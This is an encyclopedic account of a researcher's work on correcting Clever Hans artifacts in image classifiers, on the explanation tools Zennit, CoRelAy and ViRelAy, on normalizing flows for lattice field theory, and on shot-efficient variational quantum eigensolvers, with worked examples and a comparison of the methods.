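$$v \propto \sum_x \big(a(x) - \bar a\big)\big(t_x - \bar t\big),$$

where $a(x)$ is the activation of image $x$ and the bars denote averages. When an artifact is either present or absent, this is simply the difference between the average activations of the two sets, and in the example it gives (1, 0). The calculation also has no settings to tune.

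Anders was the third author of *From Hope to Safety* (Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues, 2023), which compared several ways of estimating the direction in which an artifact shifts a model's activations. The researchers inserted artifacts into images so that they could measure the actual shift. On VGG-16, the pattern-based direction had a cosine similarity of over 0.9 with the average shift, where 1 means the same direction. Directions from linear classifiers and regressions stayed below 0.6.

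This result makes the heatmap check in the original ClArC paper less convincing. In all three tests with inserted artifacts, every kind of direction, including the badly aligned ones, produced heatmaps that highlighted the artifact. A direction can therefore produce a sensible heatmap even if using it would remove the wrong information.

### Penalising sensitivity to an artifact

*From Hope to Safety* also introduced a third method, Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC). Dreyer and colleagues criticised the earlier methods for acting on all classes at once, since a feature that is misleading for one class may be valid evidence for another. They also noted that the earlier methods may remove an artifact's influence only partly.

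One of their test networks had learned to treat a visible collar as evidence against blonde hair, because the training photographs included many dark-haired men in suits. RR-ClArC fine-tunes such a network with an extra penalty,

$$L_{RR} = \big(\nabla_a f(a) \cdot v\big)^2,$$

where $f$ is the part of the network after the chosen layer and $a$ is its input. The penalty is large when a small step along $v$ would change the score. With the weights (0.5, 1) and $v = (1, 0)$ from the earlier example, the gradient along $v$ is 0.5 and the penalty is 0.25. Training therefore pushes the first weight towards zero. The user can apply the penalty to selected classes and leave the others alone.

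RR-ClArC is close to what Anders and colleagues had warned about, because it penalises a gradient explanation, though one computed inside the network. The penalty could be low if the network's output were flat around typical activations with and without the artifact but steep in between, and the artifact would still change the prediction. A lower gradient or a cleaner heatmap is therefore not enough to show that the correction worked, and the network's accuracy when the artifact is present is the better test.

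Pahde and colleagues ran this test in a revised version of their paper. They put timestamps on 1% of the melanoma pictures in the ISIC training data so that networks would associate timestamps with melanoma. They then corrected the networks with RR-ClArC and tested them with a timestamp on every picture. A ResNet-18 classified 54% of these pictures correctly without correction, 59% with a classifier-based direction and 73% with a pattern-CAV. The penalty did change what the network used, but accuracy on clean pictures fell from 84% to 76% with the pattern-CAV.

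Correction brought no such gain with real band-aids. The ResNet-18 scored 79% on pictures with an added band-aid, whether it was left uncorrected or corrected by any of the methods. The pattern-CAV lowered an EfficientNet's score from 82% to 79%. Pahde and colleagues think that these two networks hardly relied on band-aids to begin with, and note that their automatic method of cutting and pasting the band-aids is error-prone. Correction seems worthwhile only after a test has shown that the artifact affects the network.

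### Correcting fewer images, or different ones

Other researchers have tried to limit the damage to valid features. The method in *Reactive Model Correction* (2024) checks each image first and removes only the artifact directions that the check selects. Unlike with P-ClArC, a clean image can then pass through unaltered, but the result depends on the check being right.

Lorenz Linhardt, Müller and Montavon took a different approach with EGEM, which uses a clean subset of the data to prune the network. BIFOLD reports that EGEM greatly reduces Clever Hans errors, including those caused by coloured patches in skin lesion pictures. The researchers still want to make it more precise so that it doesn't damage useful neurons.

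Anders also co-wrote *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023), with Sidney Bender, Montavon and others. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) corrects the training data and does not need a CAV. A generative model alters each image just enough for the network to change its prediction, and a teacher, normally a human expert, judges whether the class has really changed. Suppose the alteration makes a watermark bolder and the network then labels an unsmiling face as smiling. The teacher keeps the label "not smiling", and CFKD adds the altered image to the training set with that label. After enough such examples, the watermark no longer predicts the label well.

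CFKD needs no artifact labels, and it can work even if every training image fits the misleading pattern. ClArC needs images with and without the artifact in at least one class, so it cannot work in that case. However, CFKD requires a large amount of computation and a teacher to judge many generated images. Work on this approach continued in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025).

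### An independent comparison, up to a point

Delzer and Bender compared these methods on small datasets with strong misleading patterns. The table shows their results for five of the nine datasets. Each figure is the average accuracy, in percent, over the four combinations of class and misleading feature, so the rare combinations count as much as the common ones. Group DRO, a standard method that does not use explanations, concentrates training on the groups with the largest errors. All the methods except CFKD received the true labels for the misleading feature.

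| Task (misleading feature) | Uncorrected | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | 51.1 | 61.3 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
| Smiling (watermark) | 51.3 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Blond hair (gender) | 72.7 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Cancer in tissue (hospital's colour cast) | 55.3 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Follicle maturity (size) | 72.5 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

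CFKD had the highest average on six of the nine datasets. But Bender is one of its inventors, and the study replaced the human expert with a network trained on balanced data. Anyone who had such data could train a good classifier on it directly. The results therefore show how CFKD performs with a very good teacher, and a real expert might be slower or less consistent.

P-ClArC's gains were smaller but more dependable. It improved the average on every dataset, including those where Delzer and Bender replaced the true labels with labels from SpRAy. RR-ClArC was usually better with true labels but sometimes failed with SpRAy's. On the follicle images it fell to 68.8%, below the uncorrected network, while P-ClArC reached 78.3%. Both methods included fine-tuning in this study, so the figures do not show how well P-ClArC works without retraining.

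Settings were hard to choose for all the methods that needed labels. On most of the datasets, each rare combination had only two validation images, so a setting could look good by chance. With true labels on the follicle images, the P-ClArC setting that did best in validation used a classifier-based direction and scored 76.6% on the test images. Replacing that direction with a pattern-CAV would have raised the test score to 81.1%, but it did no better on the validation images.

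## Research software, physics and Bayesian learning

Anders and his co-authors wrote three open-source packages to search ImageNet for artifacts. Zennit computes explanation maps, which they needed for more than a million images. CoRelAy clusters the maps, and ViRelAy lets users look through the results.

Before these packages, PyTorch, a popular library for building neural networks, had no full implementation of LRP, although researchers had published many LRP rules and advice on which rule suits which layer. In *Software for Dataset-wide XAI*, Anders and colleagues write that existing tools often offered only Gradient × Input or LRP-ε, which adds a small constant to the denominator of the basic rule. Users of these tools might therefore judge LRP by a version that its developers do not recommend for every layer.

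### One analysis through three packages

To check whether a PyTorch network has learned to recognise horses by a copyright watermark, a user first runs Zennit on every picture in the dataset and saves the attribution maps to a file.

CoRelAy then runs the SpRAy analysis on that file. In an example from the paper, it reduces each map to eight coordinates and applies k-means, a clustering algorithm, with every number of clusters from 2 to 19. It also computes a t-SNE layout, which places similar maps near each other on a flat plot. CoRelAy can store each result under an identifier computed from the data and settings that produced it. If the user later wants 25 clusters, CoRelAy reuses the stored coordinates and computes only the new clustering.

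ViRelAy shows the plot in a web browser, with a colour for each cluster. When the user selects points, the matching pictures appear below, plain, as heatmaps, or with heatmaps laid over them. The user can send a colleague a link that opens the same view.

To demonstrate the viewer, Anders and colleagues repeated Lapuschkin's analysis of the classifier that recognised horses by a watermark. The points for "bird" formed one even cloud, while "horse" had several small groups at the edge. Every picture in one of these groups had a copyright notice at the bottom, and the heatmaps showed parts of the horse counting against the class "horse". The other small groups had different copyright notices. The researchers already knew about the watermark, so this example shows that the viewer is convenient, but the ImageNet search is better evidence that the packages can reveal unknown artifacts.

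### How Zennit works

PyTorch computes gradients by passing derivatives backwards through a network, one layer at a time. It also lets programmers attach hooks, small functions that run whenever data pass through a layer. Zennit uses hooks to change what each layer passes back, so a user who asks for a gradient gets an LRP map instead.

This works because the basic LRP rule is close to a gradient calculation. It can take the form

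$$R_j = a_j \sum_k w_{jk}\,\frac{R_k}{z_k}, \qquad z_k = \sum_i a_i w_{ik}.$$

An ordinary backward pass computes the sum over $k$ if it starts from $R_k/z_k$. The neuron in the earlier LRP example has inputs 2 and 1, weights 1.5 and 1, and a relevance of 2, so $z$ is 4. The backward pass starts from 2/4 = 0.5 and returns 0.75 and 0.5. Multiplying these by the inputs gives the same shares as before, 1.5 and 0.5.

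Other rules change the inputs or weights in this calculation. LRP-γ, for example, increases the positive weights. If the second weight in the example were −1, the contributions and the basic rule's relevances would both be 3 and −1. With γ = 1, the positive weight doubles, so the contributions become 6 and −1 and the relevances become 2.4 and −0.4. The relevances still total 2, but both scores are closer to zero.

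A composite assigns a rule to each layer according to its type, name or position. One built-in composite uses LRP-ε for dense layers, where every neuron connects to every input, and LRP-γ for convolutional layers. For the first convolutional layer, it uses a separate rule that accounts for the lowest and highest possible pixel values.

Some networks need rewriting before the rules apply properly. Many contain batch normalization, which subtracts an average from a layer's output, divides by a standard deviation, then rescales and shifts the result. Suppose a layer computes $2x + 1$ and the normalization after it has mean 1, standard deviation 2, scale 4 and shift 0. Together they compute

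$$4 \cdot \frac{(2x + 1) - 1}{2} + 0 = 4x,$$

so one layer, $4x$, can replace both. Zennit calls the tool that does this a canonizer. It changes the network only temporarily, while Zennit computes the maps.

The merger leaves every prediction the same, but it can change the explanation. At $x = 3$ the output is 12, and after the merger LRP-γ assigns all of it to $x$. Without the merger, LRP-γ with γ = 1 would assign about 11.1 to $x$ if it boosted positive constants along with positive weights. The rest would go to the constants 1 and −2 in the separate layers. These constants cancel out in the merged layer.

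### Other packages and evidence of use

Anders and colleagues compared Zennit with several alternatives. Captum, also for PyTorch, offered a much wider choice of explanation methods, but they found that the only LRP rule it supported was LRP-ε and that it had no interface for custom rules. They considered iNNvestigate the closest match. It had the common LRP rules and could assign them to layers, but it worked with TensorFlow and Keras instead of PyTorch, and adding new rules was difficult. Among the packages they compared, only Zennit had canonizers.

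Zennit's own developers made this comparison, and it cites no work later than 2023, so it may not describe the current versions of Captum and iNNvestigate. At the time, a user who wanted to compare many kinds of explanation had good reason to choose Captum.

Software of this kind is often soon abandoned, and Anders and colleagues list two alternatives to Zennit, TorchRay and DeepExplain, as unmaintained. They describe Zennit as having several contributors, regular releases and a growing community. A group including Dreyer, Samek and Lapuschkin used it to build concept relevance propagation, an extension of LRP that aims to show what a network has recognised in an image as well as where. All three have worked with Anders, so this is evidence of use among his collaborators. Delzer and Bender's study, which used ViRelAy, is not fully independent either, because Bender has written a paper with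 Anders.

### Estimating free energy on a lattice

In lattice field theory, physicists replace continuous space and time with a grid and assign a number to each grid point. One complete assignment, $\phi$, is a configuration. Its probability is proportional to $\exp(-S(\phi))$, where $S$ is a quantity called the action, which the theory specifies. The total of these weights over all configurations is the partition function, $Z$. At temperature $T$, it gives the free energy,

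$$F = -T \ln Z,$$

from which physicists can work out the pressure and entropy.

There are far too many configurations to add up their weights directly. The usual method, Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), moves from one configuration to the next, visiting each in proportion to its weight. This shows how the weights compare but not their sum. With two states of weights 3 and 1, the chain visits the first three times as often as the second, and it would do the same if the weights were 30 and 10.

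Nicoli, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Estimation of Thermodynamic Observables in Lattice Field Theories with Deep Generative Models*, instead draw samples from a generative model that gives the exact probability $q(\phi)$ of each one. Anders was second of the eight authors. They estimate $Z$ as an average over $N$ samples:

$$Z \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\exp(-S(\phi_i))}{q(\phi_i)}.$$

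If the model in the two-state example chooses each state with probability 0.5, the ratios are 3/0.5 = 6 and 1/0.5 = 2, and their average is 4, the correct total. If the model matched the true probabilities, 0.75 and 0.25, both ratios would be 4 and a single sample would be enough. The closer the model is to the true distribution, the fewer samples the method needs.

The method can fail badly if the model never produces some states. A model that produces only the first state gives a ratio of 3 every time, so the estimate is 3 and the samples don't reveal the error. Nicoli and colleagues therefore ran one Markov chain as a check and averaged the inverse ratio, $q/\exp(-S)$, over its samples. The chain spends three quarters of its time in the first state, where the inverse ratio is 1/3, and the rest in the second, where it is 0. The average is 1/4, which gives the correct $Z = 4$ and shows that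 the estimate of 3 was wrong. *Flow-based sampling for lattice field theories* (2024) cites a later paper, co-written by Anders, on detecting and reducing such omissions. It also cites NeuLat, a software toolbox for this kind of sampling, with Anders as second of six authors.

The model in the 2020 paper is a normalizing flow, a network that turns random noise into configurations through reversible steps. Each step leaves the values at half of the grid points unchanged and shifts the others by amounts that a smaller network computes from the unchanged values. Subtracting the same amounts reverses the step. The shifts preserve volume in the space of configurations, so $q(\phi)$ is the probability density of the noise that produced $\phi$. Training lowers the average of $S(\phi) + \ln q(\phi)$ over the model's own samples, which brings the model closer to the true distribution without requiring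 $Z$.

Nicoli and colleagues tested the method on a simple two-dimensional theory, with grids from 16×8 to 64×8 points. They compared it with an MCMC method that starts where neighbouring points do not interact and $Z$ has an exact formula. It then strengthens the interaction step by step and adds up the changes in free energy. The MCMC method had to cross a phase transition to reach their main target, and successive samples there are very similar and so carry less information.

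With 5.6 million samples for each method, the two estimates agreed within their error bars, and the flow's estimate was significantly more precise. On the smallest grid, increasing the MCMC samples to 35.2 million did not reduce the MCMC error much. At a weaker interaction, before the phase transition, the two methods had errors of similar size, so the flow's advantage depends on whether the MCMC calculation has to cross the transition.

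The flow took about 20 hours to train and then produced all 5.6 million samples in under a minute, while the Markov chains took about 25 hours. Neither program was optimised, so these times are only a rough guide.

The largest grid had 512 points, a much simpler problem than the four-dimensional theories that physicists most want to solve. Nicoli and colleagues hoped to extend the method to quantum chromodynamics (QCD), the theory of quarks and gluons. Abbott, Boyda and colleagues have since used flows in four-dimensional QCD with two types of quark, though to reduce statistical noise in other quantities, not to calculate the absolute free energy (*Variance reduction in lattice QCD observables via normalizing flows*, 2026). The reduction hardly depended on the size of the grid, so training on a small grid can save computation on a larger one.

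### Saving measurements on a quantum computer

Anders and Nicoli also worked with Nakajima and others on the variational quantum eigensolver (VQE), a method for estimating the lowest energy of a physical system such as a molecule. A quantum computer prepares a state that depends on adjustable angles and measures its energy. An ordinary computer then chooses new angles to lower the energy, and the cycle repeats.

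Each measurement, or shot, gives a random result, so one energy reading is usually an average over hundreds or thousands of shots. *Adaptive Observation Cost Control for Variational Quantum Eigensolvers* (Anders, Nicoli and colleagues, ICML 2024) aims to reduce the total number of shots. Anders and Nicoli contributed equally as first authors.

Their method, SubsCoRe, builds on a known property of VQE. If only one gate in the quantum circuit uses a given angle $\theta$, and the other angles stay fixed, the energy has the form

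$$f(\theta) = a + b\cos\theta + c\sin\theta.$$

Three readings determine the curve. If the energies at 0°, 120° and 240° are 2, −1 and −1, the curve is $2\cos\theta$, and its lowest point is −2 at 180°, which was not one of the measured angles. An earlier method, NFT, adjusts one angle at a time in this way, usually with a fixed number of shots per reading.

SubsCoRe varies the number of shots because rough readings are good enough early on, when the energy is falling quickly, but readings need to be more precise near the minimum, where the differences are small. At each step, it sets a required accuracy based on the recent rate of progress and looks for the smallest number of shots that achieves it along the whole curve.

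This sounds like a hard search, but evenly spaced readings make it simple. Suppose each reading has variance $\sigma^2$. An ordinary fit to three evenly spaced readings gives $a$ a variance of $\sigma^2/3$, and $b$ and $c$ each a variance of $2\sigma^2/3$, with independent errors. The variance of the curve at any angle is then

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{3} + \frac{2\sigma^2}{3}\left(\cos^2\theta + \sin^2\theta\right) = \sigma^2.$$

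The curve is therefore as accurate between the readings as at them. Anders and colleagues prove a similar result for a Gaussian process, a Bayesian model that predicts a curve along with its uncertainty. In that case, the variance is also the same everywhere and slightly below $\sigma^2$. If a single shot has variance 1 and the required standard deviation is 0.1, 100 shots at each of the three points are enough. A standard deviation of 0.05 takes 400 shots at each point.

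The full version of SubsCoRe saves more shots by reusing earlier measurements, which already give a good estimate at the current best point, so it needs fewer shots there. EMICoRe, from *Physics-Informed Bayesian Optimization of Variational Quantum Circuits* (2024), uses the same kind of Gaussian process to choose where to measure, with a fixed number of shots. Anders and colleagues suggest combining the two methods.

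They tested SubsCoRe on the Ising model, a standard model of magnetism, using a simulated circuit with five qubits and three layers. Over 100 trials of 2.5 million shots each, SubsCoRe came closer to the true lowest energy than NFT, EMICoRe and a gradient-based method that also varies the number of shots. The differences were statistically significant (p < 0.05).

The simulation left out the errors of real quantum hardware, and five qubits are few enough for an ordinary computer to find the exact answer. The results are therefore easy to check, but they do not show how much SubsCoRe would save on a problem that needs a quantum computer. Anders and colleagues planned to test SubsCoRe on real devices next.

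### Bayesian learning at RIKEN

Two of Anders's co-authors had links with RIKEN AIP before he moved there. Nakajima listed it as a second affiliation in 2020, and Naima Elosegui, a co-author of the SubsCoRe paper, interned in Khan's team in the summer of 2023, according to Team ABI. The SubsCoRe paper lists only Berlin addresses for Anders, and the Bayes-Duality Project's publication list includes none of his papers. He was among the RIKEN team's participants in the project's June 2026 meeting, according to the project's *The 4th Bayes-Duality Workshop 2026* (2026).

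The project began in 2021 with $2.76 million from a joint Japanese and French funding programme, according to Team Approx-Bayes's news page. One of its main topics is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network trained only on new data can lose much of what it learned before. To avoid this, developers often retrain the network from scratch on the old and new data together.

Bayesian methods offer a way around this, at least in simple cases. Suppose someone has averaged 100 equally reliable measurements and got 10, and a new measurement gives 20. With no other prior information, the updated estimate is

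$$\frac{100 \cdot 10 + 20}{101} \approx 10.1.$$

The calculation needs only the old average and the amount of evidence behind it, not the 100 measurements. A deep network has far too many parameters for such an exact update, so Khan's team works on approximations.

The project's central idea, Bayes-duality, borrows from optimisation, where a dual problem restates the original in terms of different variables. Many learning problems have one such variable for each training example, and its size shows how much the solution depends on that example. The standard theory applies to convex problems, where every local minimum is also a global one, but training a deep network is not a convex problem. Khan and his colleagues found that natural gradients, which account for how a change in parameters alters a probability distribution, lead to a similar dual description in approximate Bayesian methods.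 They want to use this description to decide what a model should remember and what new data it needs.

The team's recent papers include *Compact Memory for Continual Logistic Regression*, which ML Anthology lists under 2025 in *Möllenhoff, Thomas*, its publication list for the team's deputy director. The paper's first author, Yohan Jung, joined the project in the same month as Anders. The project also funded *Variational Learning with Lie Group Exponential Families* (Kıral, Möllenhoff and colleagues, 2026), which develops a Bayesian learning method based on Lie groups, continuous families of transformations such as rotations.
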